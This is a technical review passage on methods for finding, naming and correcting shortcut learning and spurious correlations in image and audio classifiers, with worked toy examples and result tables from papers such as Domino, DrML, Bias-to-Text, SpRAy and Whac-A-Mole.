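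### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, presented a method that needs only a model's answers and a set of labelled validation images. It has three steps:

1. Embed every validation image with a vision-language model. For photographs this is CLIP, and for chest X-rays a similar model trained on medical images and text.
2. Divide the images into slices with a mixture model, which assumes that each image comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, true label and predicted label.
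3. Average the embeddings in a slice, subtract the average embedding of its most common class, and find the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

The second step chooses the groups that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ *P*(*j*) · *P*(*z*ᵢ | *j*) · *P*(*y*ᵢ | *j*)^γ · *P*(*ŷ*ᵢ | *j*)^γ

where *z*ᵢ is the embedding of image *i*, *y*ᵢ its true label, *ŷ*ᵢ the model's prediction and *j* a group. If γ is 0, the method groups images by appearance alone. A larger γ favours groups whose images share the same kind of error.

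The subtraction in the third step removes what the slice has in common with its class. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, for cow, grass and sand, and the slice is the ten cows on sand from the thousand photographs of cows and camels. The slice's average embedding is (1, 0, 1), and the average over all 500 cows is (1, 0.98, 0.02). The difference is (0, −0.98, 0.98), so "cow" scores 0, "grass" −0.98 and "sand" 0.98.

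Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a real or simulated model that did badly on at least one known slice, because the slice was rare, had many wrong labels or went against a correlation in the data. Domino recovered the known slices in 36% of cases, and earlier methods did so in at most 23%. For slices of photographs that went against a correlation, Domino ranked the slice's correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases 41% of the time and in the top ten 55% of the time.

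Shortcuts produce slices of this last kind, and on these the mixture model did worse than a simple baseline that sorts images by true and predicted label. This is plausible when one cue causes most of the errors in a class. For example, if nearly all the cows that a model misclassifies as camels are on sand, sorting by label already groups them, and there is little else for clustering to separate. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool can give developers a false sense of security about slices it has missed.

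### One direction of failure per class

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) used a simpler division. For each class, they trained a support vector machine on CLIP embeddings to separate the images the model got right from those it got wrong. They derived a failure direction from the classifier's boundary, just as a concept activation vector (CAV) is derived, but with errors in place of examples of a concept.

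To describe the direction in words, they compared a general caption *r*, such as "a photo of a cat", with more specific captions *c*, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". They scored each specific caption by how closely (*c* − *r*) ÷ ‖*c* − *r*‖ aligns with the direction, so only the added detail affects the score. The accuracy of the support vector machine on held-out images indicates whether the errors follow a pattern. This accuracy rose with the strength of a correlation the researchers planted.

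The main test used an age classifier trained on CelebA portraits in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images the method flagged as likely errors. On ImageNet, the method linked errors on the "tench" class to whether a person was holding the fish.

A result on chest X-rays is harder to interpret. Among patients without an effusion, the beam entered through the chest in 38% of the images, a view that doctors use when a patient is too ill to stand. These images made up 55% of the network's errors and 60% of the images the method flagged. Jain and colleagues suggest that the network may use the view as a sign of illness. But such X-rays are also usually less clear, which could cause errors without any shortcut. Checking patients who do have an effusion would help separate the two explanations. The shortcut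 should make the network miss fewer effusions in these images, while poor image quality should make it miss more.

The method finds only the most prominent failure in each class. If a class has two unrelated shortcuts, the method produces one direction, which may describe neither of them well.

### What would have corrected the error

Domino and the failure directions describe errors without looking inside the model. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, instead asked which change in concepts would make the model answer correctly. They started from a bank of 170 concepts, each with 100 images that show it and 100 that don't, and computed a CAV for each. For an image with activations *a*, the method finds the weights *w* that minimise

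−log *p*(correct label | *a* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ) + α Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ| + β‖*w*‖

where *c*ᵢ is the vector of concept *i*, scaled to the largest amount of the concept in the example images. The first term rewards a corrected answer, and the others keep the list of changed concepts short. The method also forbids adding a concept that is already present or removing one that is absent.

The toy model scores a cow as *a*₁ + 3*a*₂, where *a*₁ is cow shape and *a*₂ is grass. If it misclassifies a cow on sand with activations (1, 0), the method can't add cow shape, which the image already has, so it adds grass. The auditor sees a large positive weight on "grass" and learns that the model needed grass to recognise the cow.

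Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise five animals. In each network's training pictures, one animal always appeared with the same cue, such as dogs in snow. The researchers then explained the network's errors on pictures of that animal without the cue. The cue was among the top three concepts for 95% of the errors, compared with 4% for a network trained without the shortcut. Testing one concept at a time did nearly as well, at 91%.

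A classifier of 114 skin conditions made errors on dark-skinned patients with allergic contact dermatitis. For 23 of 24 such errors, "dark skin" was among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the prediction. The training data contained 259 images of this condition on the lightest skin and 24 on dark skin. Here the concept points to a shortage of examples rather than a shortcut, though the explanation looks the same for both.

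The method changes the activations and observes the answer, so it gives more direct evidence of reliance than a shared property does. But it still has the problem of tilted vectors, and like DISC it can only return concepts in its bank. When the researchers left the planted cue out of the bank, the method returned concepts that were similar to the cue or often occur with it, which only hint at the cause.

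### Testing an image classifier with sentences

A method that searches for errors in validation images can't find failures on kinds of images that the set lacks. If the set has no cows on sand, for example, the method can't show that a classifier fails on them. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this limit by testing classifiers with text. Its method, DrML, trains a classifier on CLIP's image embeddings and then gives it the embeddings of sentences such as "a photo of a gull in a forest". Combining a list of species with a list of places yields thousands of test cases without collecting any photographs for them.

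It is not obvious that this should work, because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap is nearly a constant vector *g*, so that an image embedding *x* and the embedding *y* of its caption satisfy *x* ≈ *y* + *g*. A linear classifier with weights *u* therefore gives

*u* · *x* ≈ *u* · *y* + *u* · *g*

The gap is also roughly perpendicular to the directions in which images differ. Training therefore puts little weight along the gap, so *u* · *g* is close to zero and the image and its caption get about the same score.

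The table compares predictions from text with accuracy on real images. The shapes come from a simple generated dataset whose training images showed only orange triangles and green squares.

| Group | Predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbird on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangle | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange square | 29.9% | 3.4% |
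| Pink triangle | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangle | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The text results matched the failures on Waterbirds almost exactly, and they also showed that the shape classifier relied on colour. But the last two rows are false alarms. Zhang and colleagues count the pink triangles as a correct discovery because the network had never seen that colour, although it classified nearly all of them correctly. Across all attribute combinations in Waterbirds, the correlation between text and image results was 0.68, so a prediction from text needs checking against some real pictures.

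Zhang and colleagues also continued training the classifier on sentences about the groups it failed on. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 32% to 56%, without any new images. They report that their method outperforms JTT, which gives more weight to training images that a first model got wrong. But on this worst group, JTT reached 59%, and Group DRO, which needs group labels, reached 74%.

DrML works only for classifiers built on a vision-language model and needs a hand-written list of attributes. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) handles other classifiers by using CLIP as a stand-in for them, and it generates the attributes with a language model. Its results therefore also depend on how closely CLIP approximates the classifier.

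### From captions to keywords

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, dispensed with a fixed list of phrases. (This is neither the Kim who introduced TCAV nor the Kim behind MONET.) Their method, Bias-to-Text, has a captioning model describe each image that the classifier got wrong, and a program extracts common keywords from the captions. CLIP then scores each keyword:

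score = average similarity to the wrongly classified images − average similarity to the correctly classified ones

The comparison is made within one class. Suppose the captions of the misclassified cows often contain "cow", "brown" and "sand", with these average similarities, multiplied by 100:

| Keyword | Wrongly classified cows | Correctly classified cows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 25.0 | 21.0 | 4.0 |
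| Brown | 22.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 |
| Cow | 27.0 | 27.0 | 0.0 |

"Cow" appears in every caption but fits both sets equally well, so its score is zero. In the real results for waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored −0.09. For blond people in CelebA, "man" scored 1.06.

These keywords describe the exceptions instead of the shortcut. A high score for "bamboo" means that the classifier fails on waterbirds in front of bamboo, and the auditor has to infer that it relies on water. This is easy with two backgrounds, but if a class has many kinds of exceptions, the auditor may not be able to infer a single cue.

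The paper reports a correlation of −0.95 between the score and accuracy on the images that match each keyword, as evidence that the score measures the severity of a bias. However, the accuracy measure also uses CLIP similarity to compare correct and incorrect images, so the two were bound to correlate strongly. Retraining is a better test. The researchers used the keywords to assign training images to groups and then applied group DRO. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.4% on CelebA, about the same as with the true group labels.

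On larger datasets, the method suggested problems that nobody had planted. CLIP tended to mistake ants on flowers for bees, and an ImageNet classifier failed on images of wardrobes from poor households, which had captions that mentioned caves. A keyword does not always indicate a fault in the classifier. "Bee" scored highly for images labelled "fly" because some of them were mislabelled images of bees.

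Five captioning models all produced the main keywords, such as "man" and "forest", but only one produced "lake". Kim, Mo and colleagues note that captioning models trained on web images may describe medical and satellite images poorly. A cue with no everyday name, such as scanner noise, is unlikely to appear in a caption.

### Making exceptions easier to find

In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to rely more on the shortcut, because networks can memorise the exceptions in their training data, as on Waterbirds. They used strong weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes the network towards a simple rule. They chose the penalty strength that made the probability of the correct label vary most within each class. A network that recognises cows by grass alone gives the label "cow" a high probability for cows on grass and a low one for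 cows on sand, whereas a network that has memorised every picture gives it a high probability for all of them.

The method then clusters the images of each class by CLIP embedding and by the second network's scores. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it matched Domino at finding the exceptions. A harder test used photographs of six classes in six contexts, with each class strongly linked to one context, which left 30 combinations that went against the pattern. On average, 62% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster belonged to the right combination, compared with 27% for Domino. Most of the gain came from the second network, whose scores alone gave 58%, while CLIP embeddings alone gave 38%.

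This procedure reveals correlations that a network can exploit, but the auditor's own model may not use them. Yenamandra and colleagues also assume that an image contains at most one spurious cue, but a skin photograph can easily contain hair, a ruler and ink.

*LADDER* (2024) defines an error slice as the images of a class that lack a given attribute, provided the error rate on them is much higher than on the class as a whole. One example is images of pneumothorax patients without a chest drain. This definition names the drain itself, whereas Bias-to-Text would look for words that describe the patients without one. *LADDER* placed more of the right images in its top ten than the methods it was compared with, especially on medical data.

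*RaVL* (2024) looks for spurious correlations in fine-tuned vision-language models by searching regions of images instead of whole images. This can separate an object from its surroundings, which a single embedding of the whole image mixes together. The paper reports a 191% improvement in identifying these correlations and an 8.2% improvement in worst-group performance.

### Whether a description explains the errors

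Most of these evaluations test whether a program can recover a slice that the experimenters already know. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson and colleagues studied how people interpret the output. Different users formed different hypotheses from the same slice. Even when a description matched most of the images in a slice, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that matched it.

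Suppose a model classifies 100 images of cows on beaches and gets ten wrong because the cows are partly hidden. A slice made of those ten images fits the description "cows on beaches", but the model's accuracy on such cows is 90%. The study therefore advises researchers not to judge a method by how many images in a slice match a common description. The auditor has to collect other images that match the description and measure the model's accuracy on them. Jain and colleagues ran a version of this check. They ranked test images by their similarity to each caption and found that accuracy was lower on those closest to the "hard" captions.

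Low accuracy on the new images doesn't prove that the named property causes the errors. Cows photographed on beaches, for example, may also be smaller or farther away. Replacing the sand with grass in the same photographs would help to show whether the sand is the cause. MONET's correlations don't prove causation either, a problem that Visual Concept Ranking tries to reduce.

### Captions for influential sounds

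Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, applied captioning to the evidence behind a model's decisions instead of its errors. An auditor can therefore use it even when every available example contains the shortcut and the model makes few mistakes. Their procedure, published in September 2026, works on recordings:

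1. Divide a recording into segments of a tenth of a second, mask different combinations of them, and estimate how much each segment affects the classifier's output.
2. Keep the most influential tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. For each model's captions of 30 recordings, ask a language model for five concepts that recur in the class and are absent from the others.
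5. Keep the concepts that at least three of the six models support.

The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always occurred with another, such as applause with laughter. They concluded that a classifier had learned the shortcut if its performance fell significantly on recordings without the second sound.

| Target and accompanying sound | Shortcut learned | Relevant concept found |
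|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | yes | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | yes | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | yes | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | yes | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | no | none |

The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. An auditor would have to listen to the recordings to recognise the fourth, wind. None of these concepts appeared for classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds. The captions also contained mistakes, such as "Explosion" for applause and "Sneezing" for a small dog.

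The accompanying sound was in every training example of the target class, so the captioning models could have mentioned it even if the classifier did not use it. Clocks did not appear in the dog concepts, which is some evidence against this, but a ticking clock is quieter than speech and easier to miss. Captioning the full recordings in the same way would show how much choosing influential segments contributes.

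The classifier trained on applause without laughter yielded "Crowd Noise" and "Beep". Bolaños and colleagues found crowd labels on 21 of the 30 recordings and music labels on 15, and suggest that abruptly cut music sounded like a beep. They present this as a sign that the method can find shortcuts beyond the planted ones. The labels show that the sounds were present but don't establish that the classifier relied on them.

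## Searching for shortcuts without a concept list

A captioning model can only name what it recognises, and methods that start from errors work only if the classifier makes errors. Other methods examine the classifier's internals to find images, units or directions that it treats unusually. A person then decides what these have in common.

### Clustering heatmaps

SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, exposed the blue padding on the aeroplane pictures in this way. It has four steps:

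1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, so that slight shifts in position matter less.
3. Link each heatmap to the most similar ones, and use spectral clustering to find groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Inspect images from each group, paying most attention to unusual groups.

Spectral clustering uses the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* holds the strength of every link between heatmaps and *D* holds the total link strength of each heatmap. Each group of heatmaps with no links to the rest adds one zero eigenvalue to *L*. For example, four heatmaps that form two separate pairs, with links of strength 1, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a link of strength 0.1 between the pairs raises the second eigenvalue to about 0.1. The number of eigenvalues near zero before a jump therefore suggests how many different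 strategies the classifier has for the class.

SpRAy needs only images of the class, and these may all contain the shortcut. It also has a good record on shortcuts that nobody had planted. Besides the padding, clustered heatmaps led Schramowski and colleagues to the agar behind the sugar beet leaves. But a person has to judge each group, because an unusual strategy can be a valid one that the classifier rarely needs. (Delzer and Bender's replication also checks how accurate SpRAy is as a source of group labels.)

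### From positions to concepts

SpRAy groups images by where the heatmap is bright, so it works best for a cue that stays in one place. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, review methods that cluster images using values from a hidden layer instead. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through every layer, so each hidden unit also receives a share of the score, called its relevance. Keeping only each unit's largest value across all positions leaves one number per unit.

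Suppose one skin image has a ruler at the top left and another has one at the bottom right. With four regions, their heatmaps might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If one hidden unit responds to rulers and another to streaks in the lesion, their relevances might be (0.9, 0.2) for the first image and (0.8, 0.3) for the second. These have a similarity of 0.99, so the images now fall into the same group.

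Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, fit a mixture model to these lists of relevances. The average of each group is a prototype, a typical combination of concepts that the network uses for the class. Prototypes help when the network usually relies on the shortcut. If most images of a disease carry a timestamp, the images without one are the outliers, and a search for unusual images would miss the shortcut.

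The same numbers can describe units instead of images. Each unit then has a list of its relevance for every image, and units that matter for the same images lie close together. A small group of units far from the rest may represent an artifact.

Pahde and colleagues compared these approaches on the melanoma class of a ResNet-50 trained on ISIC images. Clustering heatmaps isolated images with the black circle of a microscope lens, which the researchers had added to some melanoma images. It left images with rulers scattered among the others, but clustering relevances at a hidden layer grouped them together. Comparing units by relevance revealed rulers and a bluish tint, and comparing them by activation with a method called DORA revealed rulers and white hair.

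No single approach found everything. A brightness change that the researchers planted in chest X-rays was hard to see among the units but easy to find with SpRAy or PCX. Every artifact they considered turned up in at least one analysis, but they already knew what to look for. The tint and the hair weren't on their list of artifacts, so these come closer to unexpected finds. However, a group of units doesn't show that removing the tint would change a diagnosis.

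### Labelling images and pixels

These searches are the first step of Reveal to Revise, a framework that finds a shortcut, represents it as a vector, corrects the model, and tests it again. Many corrections require labels for which images, or even which pixels, contain the artifact. Pahde and colleagues therefore use the few images from a suspicious group to label the rest of the data.

The researchers first compute a concept activation vector *v* from these images and score every other image by *v* · *a*, where *a* is the image's activations. A person checks the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels, and then the researchers recompute the vector. The highest-scoring images among the supposedly clean ones contained rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed, which were new examples of known artifacts rather than new kinds.

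To mark pixels, the method multiplies each activation by the matching entry of *v* and passes the products back to the image. This produces a heatmap, and a threshold then keeps its bright parts as a mask. For the microscope artifact, the masks covered little more than the edge of the black circle, because the networks had mostly used the edge. Results also depended on the layer. Vectors from later layers detected pacemakers, but those from early layers did not, and the best layer for finding images was not always the best for marking pixels.

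The experiments used skin images, images from inside the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. Each dataset had a planted artifact, and the three image datasets also had real ones, such as pacemakers in the X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. RRR, RR-ClArC and both versions of P-ClArC made ResNet-50 more accurate on images with the planted artifact. On images without it, the reactive version of P-ClArC scored 87%, 97% and 81% on the three image datasets, while the version that projects every image scored 82%, 83% and 72%. The framework reduces labelling, but the choice of correction can still lower accuracy a lot.

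### Unusual patches in a transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into small square patches and computes activations for each one. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, use the patches both to find a shortcut and to remove it:

1. Average the activations over the patches of each validation image, and sort the images into two clusters.
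2. Take the 20 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and keep the 200 patches that differ most from those of the other cluster.
3. Have LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe these patches, and ask a language model which shortcut the descriptions suggest.
4. Let a person choose the cluster that contains the shortcut, or choose it with a formula.
5. In new images, delete the patches that resemble those of the shortcut, and retrain the last layer on images reduced in this way.

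The formula gives each cluster the score

*h* + exp(−*B*₁) + (1 − exp(−*B*₂))

where *h* is high if the cluster contains mostly one class. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the average squared errors of the predicted probabilities, *B*₁ for the cluster's main class and *B*₂ for its other class. Suppose a skin classifier gives every lesion beside a coloured bandage a 95% probability of being benign. *B*₁ is then 0.05² = 0.0025 and *B*₂ is 0.95² = 0.90, so the last two terms add up to 1.59. In a cluster where the classifier gives the correct label 90% for both classes, they add up to 1.00.

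The formula works well only when the data includes exceptions to the spurious correlation. In the skin data, 1,000 of 2,000 benign training images had bandages, compared with 10 of 2,000 malignant ones. The validation set had similar proportions and was a tenth of the size, so it would contain only about one malignant lesion with a bandage.

The table gives accuracy on the group that the shortcut harms most. The last column shows the highest accuracy among three established methods that use information about the groups.

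| Data and shortcut | Uncorrected | Patches deleted | Last layer also retrained | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images, coloured bandages | 51.7% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 66.3% |
| Knee X-rays, letter markers | 37.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 47.7% |
| Pictures of cartons, Chinese characters | 69.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% | 80.3% |

Kuhn and colleagues report the figures as worst-group accuracy, but they chose the group in advance. On the knee X-rays, average accuracy over all groups after correction was 81.0%, slightly below the 81.7% for the chosen group, so another group must have had lower accuracy. The deletions were fairly selective, removing at least one patch from 86% to 100% of the images with the shortcut and from at most 8.5% of those without it.

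Fifty people then read the language models' suggestions and chose the one most likely to describe a shortcut. They were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% for guessing. This task was easier than the blinded tests of 2022, because participants knew there was a shortcut and the researchers had checked that it was among the options.

All three shortcuts were known beforehand, and using two clusters suits data with one dominant cue. CelebA was a less controlled case. The transformer already had over 90% worst-group accuracy there, and the search produced many cues instead of the usual gender shortcut. The supplement to *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* mentions shirt collars, neckties, glasses and lipstick. The researchers used CelebA's labels for several such attributes to confirm that the cues were correlated with the classes. This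 shows a spurious correlation in the data, but not that the transformer relied on each cue.

### Concepts that would correct an error

In May 2026, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, proposed a way to rank discovered concepts by how the network would fix its own mistakes. They cut images into crops and use non-negative matrix factorisation, which expresses the activations of each crop as a sum of a few recurring parts. Each part is a candidate concept. For every misclassified image, they move the activations one step in the direction that makes the correct label more likely, then check which concepts have switched on or off:

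score = ½ × (net share of missed images in which the concept switches on + net share of false alarms in which it switches off)

The toy model that computes its cow score as *a*₁ + 3*a*₂, where *a*₁ is cow shape and *a*₂ is grass, shows why this might work. It misses a cow on sand, with activations (1, 0). The step raises both activations, but only grass switches on because cow shape was already present. The model also mistakes a camel on grass, with activations (0, 1), for a cow. A large enough step switches grass off, and cow shape was already off. Grass gets a score of 1 and cow shape gets 0.

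The argument assumes that a missed cow still looks like a cow to the network and that a camel doesn't. If a mole has the irregular streaks of a melanoma, the step may switch the streaks off, making a valid sign of melanoma look like a shortcut. The method is therefore riskier for classes that resemble each other.

Vitry and colleagues tested it on familiar shortcuts. They deleted every concept with a score above 0.55 from the activations, without retraining the network.

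| Worst-group accuracy | Unchanged | High-scoring concepts deleted | Random concepts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds concepts clearly represented plants and sea. In CelebA, the concepts were only weakly correlated with gender, and the example for blond hair seemed to represent the hair's length and shape. Those features could be a cue in their own right or a substitute for gender, and a person has to decide which. The method also needs a labelled set with enough errors. BEE, described in bit-ml's *bee aware of spuriousness*, avoids this requirement by examining how fine-tuning changes a classifier's weights. It produces a shortlist of suspicious concepts for each class, and a developer then has to test them.

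### Concept circuits

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts in the connections between concepts. Their work, published in September, uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder learns to reproduce part of a transformer's computation from a small number of active features, and each feature can contribute to several later layers. The connection from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

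*w* = (sum of what *s* writes to the layers in between) · (what *t* reads)

If "graffiti" writes (0, 2) and "freight car" reads (1, 3), the weight is 6. The weight depends only on the trained transcoder, so it is the same for every image. To build a concept circuit, which is a map of the model, the researchers multiply this weight by the share of images in which both features are active.

They then choose a feature with a strong influence on a class and examine the features connected to it. A feature with a high weight counts as causal if it is often active in images of the class, and as spurious if it is rarely active in them. A feature that is often active but has a low weight doesn't help to distinguish the class.

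In an ImageNet transformer, this rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported both, so the examples show that the rule can recover real shortcuts but not that it can find unknown ones. A person also has to look at the images that activate a feature most strongly to recognise that it represents graffiti.

The rule depends on what counts as normal for a class. Chen and colleagues combined images from ImageNet and two other collections to avoid the bias of any single one. This approach works for graffiti, which most freight cars lack, but it would fail for the thousand photographs of cows and camels, where grass appears with 98% of the cows and would count as causal. The rule could also count a valid but rare feature, such as unusual plumage, as spurious.

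High weights between features that are rarely active together can also arise by accident, because many features share the same internal channels. Chen and colleagues warn of this, and these accidental weights resemble the pattern that their rule treats as a shortcut. To test the weights, they disabled the ten highest-ranked concepts in the circuit for each of 50 classes. Accuracy fell from 70% to 44% when the ranking used weights adjusted for joint activity, but only to 60% with the unadjusted weights. Disabling a flagged feature and measuring the effect on its class would help rule out an accident.

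To correct the shortcut, they compared the features active for Waterbirds images with water and with land, and disabled those that appeared in only one of the two circuits. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. SpLiCE, an earlier method in which a person picks the background concepts, reached 60% on waterbirds on land. But the new method requires knowing which training images show water, so the shortcut was already known in this case.

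### Following a concept through the layers

*Representation Is Not Reliance*, listed for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, addresses cases in which a model performs worse on new data but nobody knows what the shortcut looks like. It describes finding concepts in a network trained on data with a shortcut and tracking them from layer to layer. These concepts predicted the label in the biased data but not after the data changed.

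The researchers then looked for the same concepts, defined by example images, in a network trained without the bias. The network still encoded them as distinct patterns in particular parts of the image. When the test data linked the concepts to the label again, these patterns also predicted the label. Such a network does not necessarily rely on the cue, just as the toy model encodes grass without using it.

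Weakening the image regions that carried the concepts gave more direct evidence, because it changed how much the predictions relied on those concepts. The concepts stayed traceable through most layers and faded only at the end, where the network combines all positions. The benchmark was made for studying spurious correlations, so the researchers knew there were some to find. A person still has to judge whether a concept belongs to the task.

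*Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the opposite mismatch can also occur, where a cue affects the output before a linear model can easily read it from the activations. It also reports that a cue's effect on the activations can spread beyond the cue's own location while that location still controls the answer. This complicates identifying a shortcut by its patches at the last layer, which may carry information from elsewhere. Kuhn and colleagues choose patches at the last layer but reduce this problem by deleting them before the first.

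### Camera traces

All these methods end with a person looking at pictures, which helps little if the cue is invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined traces that cameras and image software leave in the pixels. Some come from processing, such as the strength of JPEG compression, and others from the camera model, exposure time or focal length. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so a trace of the focal length is a clue to the subject.

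To measure encoding, the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the camera or compression setting from a network's activations. To measure reliance on processing, they classified each test image by its most similar training images under two conditions. In one, training images of the correct class had the same processing as the test image and all others had different processing. In the other, they reversed this. A network unaffected by processing would be equally accurate in both conditions, so the difference in accuracy shows how much processing affects its classifications.

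They then deliberately linked compression to class by randomly assigning one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and varying the share of training images saved with their class's setting. As the share rose, ResNet-50 encoded compression more strongly and the distraction increased. With strong links, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same link. The networks also became better at identifying resizing, camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

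The natural link between compression and class in ImageNet is much weaker, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and weak planted links caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. For camera settings in a sample of LAION, the link was 0.255. Networks trained on subsets with a stronger link (0.396) were more distracted, and those trained on subsets with a weaker link (0.166) tended to be less distracted.

Stojnić and colleagues did not ask anyone to interpret example images, but the football pictures suggest that the images that most activate a direction for long focal lengths would show players on a pitch, and that a viewer would call the concept "football". A captioning model would probably make the same mistake. Heatmaps would not help either, because the trace covers the whole image. Unlike the inverted colours in the emergency department's X-rays, the trace is not visible to someone looking at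 the image.

Finding such a trace therefore requires records of how the images were made, or copies of the same images with different processing, and someone has to decide which settings to test. The researchers already suspected these traces because earlier work had shown that networks encode them. Using generated images doesn't avoid the problem, since networks trained on Stable Diffusion images, all saved with the same compression, were about as sensitive as those trained on real photographs.

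Correction depends less on naming the exact trace. Randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to grey during training greatly reduced sensitivity to both processing and camera settings. It also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. For already trained models, adding a linear layer trained to hide only the JPEG setting also reduced sensitivity to other traces. The layer often improved accuracy on unusual images, most of all for the most sensitive models, but it sometimes harmed models that were not very sensitive to begin with, such as DINOv2.

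## Checking whether a correction worked

A corrected network may still use the shortcut, may have replaced it with another, or may have lost information it needed. Each of the usual checks tests for only some of these problems, and scores on some checks can improve while the network relies on the shortcut as much as before.

### Accuracy, and what it leaves out

A successful correction can lower overall accuracy, and so look like a failure, because the shortcut gives the right answer on most ordinary test images. In the thousand photographs of cows and camels, a classifier that uses only the background is right 98% of the time. If a correction makes it recognise 90% of cows and 90% of camels on either background, its overall accuracy falls to 90%, while its worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%.

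Worst-group accuracy only counts right and wrong answers, so it can miss a cue that still affects the classifier's score. Suppose a corrected classifier gives a clearly visible cow 4 points, adds 1 point for grass, subtracts 1 for sand, and answers "cow" if the total is above zero. The cow scores 5 on grass and 3 on sand, so both answers are right. A half-hidden cow that earns only 0.5 points scores 1.5 on grass but −0.5 on sand, where the classifier gets it wrong. If all the test photographs show clearly visible cows, worst-group accuracy is 100% even though the classifier still relies on the background.

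Testing a model on images from a new source, such as another hospital, can expose a shortcut that nobody has listed. But accuracy can also fall at a new hospital because the patients or the image quality differ. High accuracy there may only mean that the shortcut works at both hospitals, as DeGrave and colleagues warned about COVID-19 classifiers.

Changing the cue in an image is a more direct test, since everything else can stay the same. The result still depends on the edit, as it did when Schramowski and colleagues put two different colours behind the sugar beet leaves. The test also requires knowing what the cue is.

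### When one correction strengthens another shortcut

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied images with more than one shortcut in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Their dataset, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. They found that correcting a network's reliance on one could increase its reliance on the other.

Correcting one shortcut can leave a classifier relying on another. Suppose the background and another object in the picture both predict a car's label in the training data. If a correction makes the background useless, the classifier can still easily reduce its training error by using the object, and a check that covers only the background may make the correction look successful. For example, if the object matches the label in 95% of the pictures for each combination of two labels and two backgrounds, a classifier that uses only the object is 95% accurate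 in all four groups, but it misclassifies every car whose object doesn't match its label.

Finding this failure requires eight groups, one for each combination of label, background and object. Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups, so ten cues make 2,048, most of which would be empty in a realistic dataset. Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble, which combines several final layers to handle multiple shortcuts.

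### What a network can lose with the cue

Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features fully determine the answer. Their theory covers linear models with more weights than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data and training finds the one with the smallest norm.

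A small example shows how this does harm. Suppose a model has one input each for a visible head, visible legs and grass, and learns from a single picture of a cow on grass with only its head visible. The target score is 1. The smallest weights that produce this score are 0.5 for the head, 0 for the legs and 0.5 for grass. Without the grass input, they are 1 for the head and 0 for the legs. Every picture in the table shows a cow, so the correct score is always 1.

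| New picture | Score with the grass input | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head visible, on grass | 1 | 1 |
| Only legs visible, on grass | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head visible, on sand | 0.5 | 1 |

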